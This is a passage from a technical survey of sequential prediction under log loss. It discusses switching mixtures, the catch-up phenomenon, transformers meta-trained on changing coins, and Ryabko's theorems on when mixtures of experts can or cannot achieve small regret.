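If the base predictor ρ is a mixture of experts, PTW can also track the best expert without needing a switching rate. However, the guarantee is weak, with a regret bound of 132 bits for 2 experts, 1,000 steps and 3 switches, compared with 30.5 bits for Fixed Share at its best switching rate. *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2025) extends PTW to bandit problems, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the outcome of its choice.

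### Switching when the source stays the same

The best forecaster can change even if the source does not. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) compares two Markov chains on the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One predicts each character from the previous character, and the other from the previous two. With 64 different characters, the simpler chain would have 64 contexts to learn and the other 4,096. The simpler chain therefore predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters, building up a lead of some 40,000 bits, and the other predicted better after that.

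An ordinary mixture of the two chains follows whichever has the smaller total log loss so far. It followed the simpler chain until about character 310,000, when the more complex one had made up its 40,000-bit deficit. Over the 210,000 characters before that, the mixture lost about 0.19 bits per character more than the chain that was already predicting better. Van Erven and colleagues call this the catch-up phenomenon. It affects any mixture over models of different sizes, including Boris Ryabko's mixture over Markov orders, although the average loss of Ryabko's mixture still vanishes eventually.

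Their remedy, the switch distribution, is a mixture over sequences of models, like Fixed Share. Each sequence specifies how many models it uses, which ones, and when it switches, and its weight is the product of the prior probabilities of these choices. Suppose the prior gives probability 2^(−m) to using m models in a row, 1/(k(k+1)) to model k, and 1/(t(t+1)) to a first switch after t symbols. The sequence that uses the simpler chain for 100,000 characters and the other one afterwards then has a weight of about 2^(−39), so the forecaster can save about 40,000 bits with at most 39 bits of regret relative to that sequence.

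With this prior, the switch distribution's log loss on any string is at most 1 bit more than that of the ordinary mixture, so it adds little loss even if switching never helps. Each later switch adds about log2 t bits, plus a constant, so the method suits data with few switches. The computation per step is proportional to the number of models.

The switch distribution addresses an old problem in choosing between models. Criteria such as BIC eventually select the true model if it is a candidate, while criteria such as AIC often predict better when every candidate is only an approximation. Van Erven and colleagues prove that the switch distribution has both advantages under broad conditions. One of their examples uses histograms to forecast numbers between 0 and 1 drawn from an unknown smooth density. More bins follow the density more closely but need more data to learn, so the best number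 of bins grows roughly as n^(1/3), where n is the number of observations.

The smallest total loss that any predictor can guarantee in this problem is of order n^(1/3), and the switch distribution attains this order. Earlier results suggest that the ordinary mixture has a loss larger by a factor of order (log n)^(2/3), but van Erven and colleagues had no proof. A predictor that always uses n^(1/3) bins also attains the best order, but if the true density is flat, it keeps adding unnecessary bins, while the switch distribution ends up using only one. These results concern the total loss, so they allow larger losses at some steps, as long as such steps become increasingly rare.

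The models in the switch distribution learn from all the data and never restart. This helps with the novel, because the larger chain has already learned from the first 100,000 characters when the forecaster switches to it. If the source itself changes, the forecaster needs models that restart, as in the run-length recursion.

### Networks trained on changing coins

Each of these mixtures uses a prior that someone specified by hand. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) asked whether a neural network could learn such a prior from examples. They repeatedly generated a new binary sequence from a random coin whose bias changed over time, and trained the network to predict each next symbol under log loss.

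In theory, this should work because no predictor has a smaller expected log loss on the training data than the mixture of all the sources the training procedure can draw, weighted by how often it draws them. The ideal network therefore forecasts exactly as this mixture does. A real network does so only if it can represent the mixture and training finds the right parameters.

The sequences had 256 symbols, and each segment's bias was drawn from the prior behind the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule. The change times followed one of four patterns. Two were the priors of PTW and Willems's linear method, and each method is the exact Bayesian mixture for its own prior. In the third, segments had a fixed length, and in the fourth, a random length between 1 and 256. Another baseline, the KT Oracle, restarted the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule at the true change times. Genewein and colleagues measured loss relative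 to a forecaster that knows every change time and bias, and averaged it over 10,000 sequences. They trained each type of network from ten random starting points.

The networks were transformers and several kinds of recurrent network, which carry a memory of limited size from one symbol to the next. On data from Willems's prior, every network matched the linear method almost exactly, whatever its starting point. On data from the PTW prior, results varied more between starting points, but the best run of each type came close to the optimum, except for the simplest recurrent network, which had slightly higher loss. With segments of fixed length, the networks learned when the changes would come and matched the KT Oracle, though they still had to learn each new bias.

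The networks did less well when the changes followed an unfamiliar pattern. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on the two Bayesian priors and tested them on segments of random length. Networks trained on Willems's prior performed much like the linear method. Those trained on the PTW prior were slightly more robust than PTW, and the more closely a network had matched PTW in training, the less robust it was. Networks trained directly on random segment lengths beat the linear method on such data, for which no efficient exact mixture was known.

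On sequences longer than 256 symbols, every network's loss relative to PTW grew. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network designed to retain information for longer, performed best. The transformer predicted poorly from symbol 256 onwards. On a 512-symbol test sequence with no changes, an LSTM's loss was highest around symbols 128 and 384. During training, changes had been most common at symbol 128, the midpoint of each training sequence.

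These experiments used small networks and single coins, but by 2026 researchers were testing transformers on richer sources. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers only on sources that never change, then tested them on sources that change after 256 symbols. Each symbol in their 64-symbol alphabet stands for a pair of values, and each value follows its own Markov chain. At the change, one or both chains receive new transition probabilities. The Bayesian mixture for unchanging sources keeps combining data from before and after the change, so it recovers slowly.

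At symbol 1,024, long after the change, one new chain still added 0.173 bits per symbol to the loss. Two new chains should add twice as much, 0.345 bits, and they added 0.350 to the transformer's loss. Any predictor that treats the two chains separately and in the same way would show this doubling. The close agreement between the transformer's and the mixture's losses before, during and after the change is better evidence that the transformer behaves like the mixture. Feder and Urbanke suggest that language models may adapt to shifts in a text just as slowly, but they tested only artificial sources and networks of at most 26 million parameters.

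Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained transformers on sequences of 30 input-output pairs. The linear rule connecting inputs to outputs changed once in each sequence, between steps 10 and 20. The researchers also varied how much information the network had about the time of the change. In 5,000 test sequences with a change at step 12, the network that had only the range of possible times closely matched the Bayesian average over all possible change times.

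Its squared error still jumped at the change, to almost ten times that of a network that knew the time in advance, and it took several more steps to recover. A network that learned of the change one step late recovered immediately. The Bayesian average's error also jumps, so poor training did not cause the jump. Uncertainty about the change also raised the error beforehand, because a forecaster who expects a change at any moment cannot rely fully on the current rule.

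Dudley and colleagues also prove that a transformer can approximate this Bayesian average as closely as desired. Its first layer computes running totals. Later layers subtract the total up to each candidate change time from the current total, which leaves only the total for the new segment. The construction needs one attention head (a unit that looks up earlier positions) for each candidate time, so if the change can come at any time, the network must grow with the length of the sequence, just as the linear method needs more forecasters. The proof covers a single change and does not show that training will find the right settings.

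Information about change times also helped with real data. When Dudley and colleagues gave a pretrained forecasting model the dates of policy changes in Thailand, its errors in predicting infectious disease cases fell by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before a change.

### Change times that follow no pattern

Training cannot remove the loss that comes from arbitrary change times, because the minimum loss at a steady change rate applies to every predictor, including a trained network. A network trained on segments of exactly 20 symbols loses nothing on locating the changes as long as the segments keep that length. If changes come equally often but at arbitrary times, there is a source on which the network loses at least h(0.05) ≈ 0.286 bits per symbol in the long run. Training in effect chooses the weights of a mixture, which must sum to 1, so putting more weight on the patterns in the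 training data leaves less for all the others.

The loss can vanish if the change times follow some rule, even an unknown one. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) considers a finite number of stationary sources that take turns on an unknown schedule. The schedule must be primitive recursive, meaning a program can compute it using only loops whose number of iterations is fixed before they start. There are only countably many such schedules, so identifying the right one adds only a bounded loss. A single predictor is asymptotically optimal if the sources are independent of one another. Otherwise, symbols from one source could help to predict another.

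## When no combination of the experts works

Many forecasters can model some aspects of a source but know that the rest will never become predictable. Daniil Ryabko (2018), in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*, gives stock prices and the next letter of a written text as examples. The forecaster can enlarge the model until it contains the source, for instance by allowing arbitrary change times or an arbitrary slow-moving trend, and accept a positive V. Or the forecaster can keep the smaller model, treat its members as experts and aim for small regret on whatever data arrive.

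Ryabko recommends using the larger model class because it is more likely to contain the source. When it does, some mixture over the class predicts about as well as any predictor can. Otherwise, every mixture of the experts may fail, even when another predictor could achieve small regret.

### A mixture that matches any predictor

Take any class C and any predictor ρ, which need not belong to C. Ryabko proves that some mixture ν of countably many members of C satisfies

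L_n(μ, ν) ≤ L_n(μ, ρ) + 8 log2 n + O(log log n)

for every μ in C and every n. This is why some mixture always attains V.

The proof covers the strings of length n with the members of C. Here, μ leads ρ by b bits on a string if μ gives the string 2^b times the probability that ρ does.

1. Set aside the strings on which μ trails ρ by more than log2 n bits. Their total probability under μ is at most 1/n.
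2. Sort the other strings into narrow bands according to the size of the lead, and consider the band where it is about b bits. Each member of C has its own set of strings in this band.
3. Choose the member whose set has the highest probability under ρ, then the member whose set adds the most new probability, and so on. The additions do not overlap and never grow, so the l-th is at most 1/l.
4. After l choices, the strings in any other member's set that remain uncovered therefore have probability at most about 1/l under ρ, and at most about 2^b/l under that member. This is negligible once l is somewhat larger than 2^b.
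5. Mix the chosen members, giving the l-th a weight slightly below 1/l. Each covered string has a chosen member that leads ρ by b bits and has a weight of roughly 2^(−b). The lead and the weight cancel, so the mixture gives the string about the same probability as ρ does.

Specifying the length, the band and the member takes 8 log2 n bits, including some rounding. The uncovered strings add only a few more. For example, let C be the set of all binary sequences and let ρ always predict one half. Each member's loss is n bits lower than ρ's, but only on its own string, so covering all strings takes 2^n members. Dividing the weight among them adds n bits of loss, which equals the loss of ρ.

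A mixture's extra loss over ρ cannot always stay below a constant. Let C be the set of sequences that are 0 from some time on, and let ρ again predict one half, so that it loses n bits on every string of length n. In any mixture over C, the total weight r_n of the sequences that still have a 1 at position n or later tends to 0. Only these sequences can begin with a string of length n that ends in 1, so the mixture gives the 2^(n−1) such strings a total probability of at most r_n. On at least one of them it loses at least n − 1 + log2(1/r_n) bits, so its extra loss over ρ grows without limit, though possibly very slowly.

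It is not known how much of the 8 log2 n is necessary. This matters for small classes. Over 1,000 coin tosses, 8 log2 n is about 80 bits, while the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule loses at most 6 bits in total.

The proof does not give a usable algorithm either. It assumes a good predictor ρ, which is what the forecaster is trying to find, and then requires a search over a possibly uncountable class at every length. In his 2018 paper, Ryabko writes that perhaps the most important step still missing is a general method for finding the weights.

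### Experts that no mixture can combine

In *Things Bayes can't do* (2016), Ryabko constructs a set of experts for which small regret is possible but no mixture of them achieves it. The alphabet is {0, 1, 2}. There is one expert for each sequence x of 0s and 1s in which the share of 1s tends to p, where p is a fixed number below 1/2, say 0.1. As long as the data agree with x, the expert forecasts a 1 with probability 0.1 and a 0 with probability 0.9. After the first disagreement, it always forecasts a 2 with certainty.

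If the data are the sequence x, the expert for x loses 3.32 bits on each 1 and 0.15 bits on each 0, an average of h(0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits per symbol. A coin of bias 0.1 loses exactly as much on x and on all the other sequences. Ryabko's predictor is an equal mixture of this coin, a forecaster that gives each symbol probability 1/3, and a mixture of all sequences that end in an unbroken run of 2s. On x it loses at most log2 3 ≈ 1.6 bits more than the expert for x. The other two components handle the remaining data, and the predictor's average regret vanishes on every source.

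Now take any mixture φ of the experts themselves. For a string of 0s and 1s,

φ(x_1…x_n) = (the coin's probability of x_1…x_n) × W(x_1…x_(n−1))

where W is the total prior weight of the experts whose sequences begin with x_1…x_(n−1). The first factor costs 0.469 bits per symbol. The second is also a predictor's probability for a string, because the weights of all strings of one length sum to 1. If tosses of the coin produce x, no predictor can average less than h(0.1) bits per symbol, so W costs at least another 0.469. The argument with Fatou's lemma, used earlier for sequences that flip, then gives a sequence on which the mixture's long-run average loss is at least 2h(0.1) ≈ 0.938 bits.

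The extra loss comes from experts that have just been wrong. Suppose the prior picks x by tossing the coin, which is the best choice. Whenever a 1 occurs, the experts that predicted a 0 there hold 90% of the weight, and they now predict a 2. The mixture therefore gives the next 0 or 1 only a tenth of the probability that the coin gives it, which adds 3.32 bits of loss.

If each expert had given its own sequence probability 1, as with the sequences whose share of 1s tends to 1/3, a mixture would have lost only 0.469 bits per symbol. But over 1,000 symbols, each expert here gives its own sequence a probability of only about 2^(−469), and the mixture must also identify that expert among roughly 2^469 alternatives.

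Some of these losses can be infinite, for instance when an expert assigns probability 1 to a 2 and a 0 occurs. To avoid this, Ryabko replaces every expert with an equal mixture of itself and the uniform forecaster, which limits the loss to log2 3 ≈ 1.585 bits per symbol, plus 1 bit for the whole sequence. This limit does not change the averages at p = 0.1. Above p ≈ 0.24, where 2h(p) exceeds 1.585, the mixture does no better than the uniform forecaster.

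### Other ways to combine the same experts

Ryabko argues that Bayesian mixtures, minimum description length methods and the usual algorithms for expert advice all fail here. All of them penalise experts, and each expert already gives its own sequence so little probability that any further penalty is too much. He concludes that the forecaster has to look completely outside the set of experts.

This conclusion is too strong, because the predictor from the simpler counting test uses only the experts and succeeds on this example. It gives each string the highest probability that any expert gives it, divided by c_n, the sum of these maxima over all strings. For strings of 0s and 1s, the maxima are the coin's probabilities, which sum to 1. For each k from 1 to n − 1, the maxima for strings with k symbols from {0, 1} followed only by 2s are the coin's probabilities for the first k symbols, which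 also sum to 1. All other strings have probability 0 under every expert, so c_n = n.

On every string of 1,000 symbols, this predictor loses at most log2 1,000 ≈ 10 bits more than the best expert. Combining the predictors for all lengths adds about 21 bits, for a regret of at most 31 bits. Every mixture of the experts has a regret of hundreds of bits on typical sequences of this length. More generally, the method's regret per symbol vanishes whenever log2 c_n grows more slowly than n. Its weakness is the amount of computation it requires, since c_n is in general a sum over exponentially many strings.

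Since 2020, researchers have developed both this method and mixtures over altered experts, mostly for problems in which the forecaster sees side information before each symbol. *Tight Bounds on Minimax Regret under Logarithmic Loss via Self-Concordance* (2020) determines the smallest possible regret against Lipschitz experts, whose forecasts change only gradually with the side information. In *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022), Wu, Heidari and colleagues use a Bayesian mixture over a smaller set of forecasters that approximate the experts and avoid probabilities too close to 0. Ryabko's negative theorem concerns only priors on the experts themselves, so it does not apply to this mixture. The paper's upper and lower bounds on regret match for several classes of smooth experts.

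*Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* (Liu, Attias and Roy, 2024) generalises the sum c_n to forecasting with side information. It proves that, for any set of experts, the logarithm of the generalised sum in the worst case equals the smallest regret a forecaster can guarantee. The best predictor for a fixed number of rounds is a corresponding version of the rescaled maximum.

### Stationary processes as experts

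For some sets of experts, no method gives vanishing regret. The set of stationary processes is one example, even though Boris Ryabko's mixture has vanishing average loss when a stationary process generates the data.

Daniil Ryabko's proof uses a hidden counter, like the one in the result on errors that never stop. At each step the counter goes up by one with probability 2/3 and returns to 0 with probability 1/3. For any binary sequence t, the process outputs the letter a when the counter is at 0 and the k-th symbol of t when it is at k. This process is stationary for every t.

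Suppose the data are the sequence t itself. The expert built from t predicts them correctly as long as the counter keeps rising, so it loses about log2(3/2) ≈ 0.585 bits per symbol. A predictor with vanishing regret would have to average at most 0.585 bits per symbol on every binary sequence, which is impossible because V = 1 for the class of all binary sequences.

The experts predict t well, although they would almost never generate it. When an expert generates the data, its counter keeps returning to 0, so the forecaster sees the beginning of t repeatedly and can learn it. When the data is t, the forecaster sees each symbol of t only once.

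Ryabko also gives an exact condition, in terms of Hausdorff dimension, for the closely related goal of matching the best expert on every fixed sequence, where each average loss is measured by its lower limit (lim inf). For every α, the set of sequences on which some expert averages at most α bits must have dimension at most α. The stationary experts violate this condition, because every binary sequence has some stationary expert that averages at most 0.585 bits on it, and the set of all binary sequences has dimension 1 when dimension is measured in bits. The experts that follow a coin along one sequence satisfy the condition with equality, since they lose h(p) bits on a set of dimension h(p).

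### Assuming that some expert is good enough

In what Ryabko calls the middle case, the forecaster assumes that at least one expert's average loss vanishes on the data and aims to make its own average loss vanish too. Ryabko proves that if any predictor achieves this for a set of experts, so does a mixture of countably many of those experts. The proof again uses a covering, but the result is only asymptotic. He leaves open whether a bound like 8 log2 n holds at each finite time.

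The middle case can be solvable when vanishing regret is impossible. Give each binary sequence t an expert that assigns probability 2/3 to the next symbol of t while the data agree with t, and 1/2 to each symbol afterwards. Vanishing regret is impossible because each expert averages 0.585 bits on its own sequence, while any forecaster averages at least 1 bit on some sequence. But if an expert's average loss vanishes on some source, the data from that source must eventually depart from t with probability 1, after which the expert always assigns 1/2. A forecaster that assigns 1/2 from the start therefore has the same average loss in the long run.

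Even the middle case has no solution for the set of stationary experts. Suppose the counter starts from 1 instead of 0, rises from j to j + 1 with probability j²/(j + 1)², and otherwise returns to 1. The chance of rising n − 1 times in a row from 1 is then 1/n². The expert for t loses only 2 log2 n + 0.7 bits on the first n symbols of t, or about 21 bits in 1,000 symbols, so its average loss vanishes. Every binary sequence has such an expert, so a solution to the middle case would have vanishing average loss on all binary sequences, which is impossible.

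The table shows, for each set, whether one predictor can meet each goal.

| Set of processes or experts | Source belongs to the set | Some expert's loss vanishes | Vanishing regret on any data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any countable set | yes | yes | yes |
| All finite-memory processes | yes | yes | yes |
| Coin of bias p along one sequence | yes | yes | yes, but not with a mixture of the experts |
| Probability 2/3 along one sequence | yes | yes | no |
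| All stationary processes | yes | no | no |

The finite-memory processes are uncountable, but a countable subset comes arbitrarily close to all of them in log loss per symbol, on all strings at once. Ryabko proves that a mixture over such a subset always has vanishing regret.

### Larger models or smaller regret

The counterexample does not apply to countable sets of experts, such as the set of all computable predictors, because the mixture bound covers them. But no computable predictor can compete with all the others on every sequence. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* constructs a computable predictor whose average regret against each primitive recursive predictor, measured by the expected number of wrong guesses, vanishes on every sequence. The predictor adds expert e to its pool at time e(e + 1)/2, with prior weight 1/((e + 1)(e + 2)).

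This combination can do much better than its members. On one computable sequence, every primitive recursive forecaster is wrong half the time in the long run, while the average loss of the combination, with a suitable ordering of the experts, tends to 0. The combination also reaches the lowest achievable error rate on every typical output of a computable stationary ergodic source. The method is impractical because primitive recursive programs can take astronomically long to run.

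The strongest argument for regret is that the guarantee holds without any assumption about the source, and anyone can check it afterwards on the string that occurred. By contrast, no finite amount of data can refute the assumption that a source changes at a long-run rate of at most α, because every finite string is the beginning of some sequence in that class. A reviewer of Ryabko's 2010 paper described expert advice as "prequential", the statistician Philip Dawid's term for judging forecasters only by their forecasts and the observed outcomes.

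Ryabko replies that when the data are random, as in games or markets, a forecaster may want to favour experts whose probabilities are closer to the true ones, even if the true ones are never observed. With log loss, though, this aim agrees on average with favouring experts that have low loss on the observed data, because the true probabilities cancel out of the expected regret. The two approaches also come close in Willems's predictor for changing coins. Its bound holds on every string against every pattern of changes, and it implies the upper bound on V for the larger class.

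Regret bounds exist for some very large sets too. Vovk (2017), in *Competing with stationary prediction strategies*, constructs an algorithm that asymptotically performs as well as the best continuous stationary strategy, without any assumption about how the data arise. A strategy is stationary if it does not depend explicitly on the time, and continuous if the distant past has little influence on its forecasts. This does not contradict the impossibility result for stationary processes, because the hidden counter's position can depend on symbols arbitrarily far back.

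*Competitive on-line learning with a convex loss function* points out that guarantees of this kind are hard to interpret if the forecasts influence what happens next, because the guarantees compare the forecaster with experts on the same data. For example, a large investor who had followed another expert might have faced different prices.

If the forecaster enlarges the model so far that too much is arbitrary, V reaches its maximum, as it does for changing sources with unlimited memory. A predictor that always outputs one half then attains V without learning anything.

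A forecaster can avoid this by mixing, with equal weights, a predictor for the larger model and one with small regret against a chosen set of experts. On any string, the mixture loses at most 1 bit more than the better of the two. The forecaster can therefore guard against arbitrary changes and still benefit if a simple expert predicts the data well.

### Models that describe only part of a source

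Another approach is to enlarge the model piece by piece. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) represents a partial description of a source by the set of all distributions that agree with it, and assumes that at least one description on a countable list is correct. An opponent may choose any source that fits this description, and may even respond to the forecasts. The forecasting method uses imaginary gamblers whose bets are sure to be profitable if a particular description is correct.

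*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* proves a guarantee in bits for a mixture over all processes computable by a program with access to a reflective oracle. The proof extends a partial rule to a complete forecaster, which follows the rule where it applies and copies the mixture's forecasts everywhere else. Programs in the class can copy these forecasts because they can query the oracle about them.

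Where the new forecaster copies the mixture, the two have the same log loss, so any advantage comes from the positions where the rule applies. The total advantage is at most the length of the rule's description in bits, plus a constant. This avoids the problem with repeated bits, where a gain on the arbitrary symbols could offset extra loss on the predictable ones.

The rule may also give only a lower and an upper limit for the probability of a 1. The mixture's forecasts then approach that range with probability 1, whichever source satisfying the limits produces the data. No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but a program can approximate some such oracle with guesses that eventually converge, at an unknown rate.
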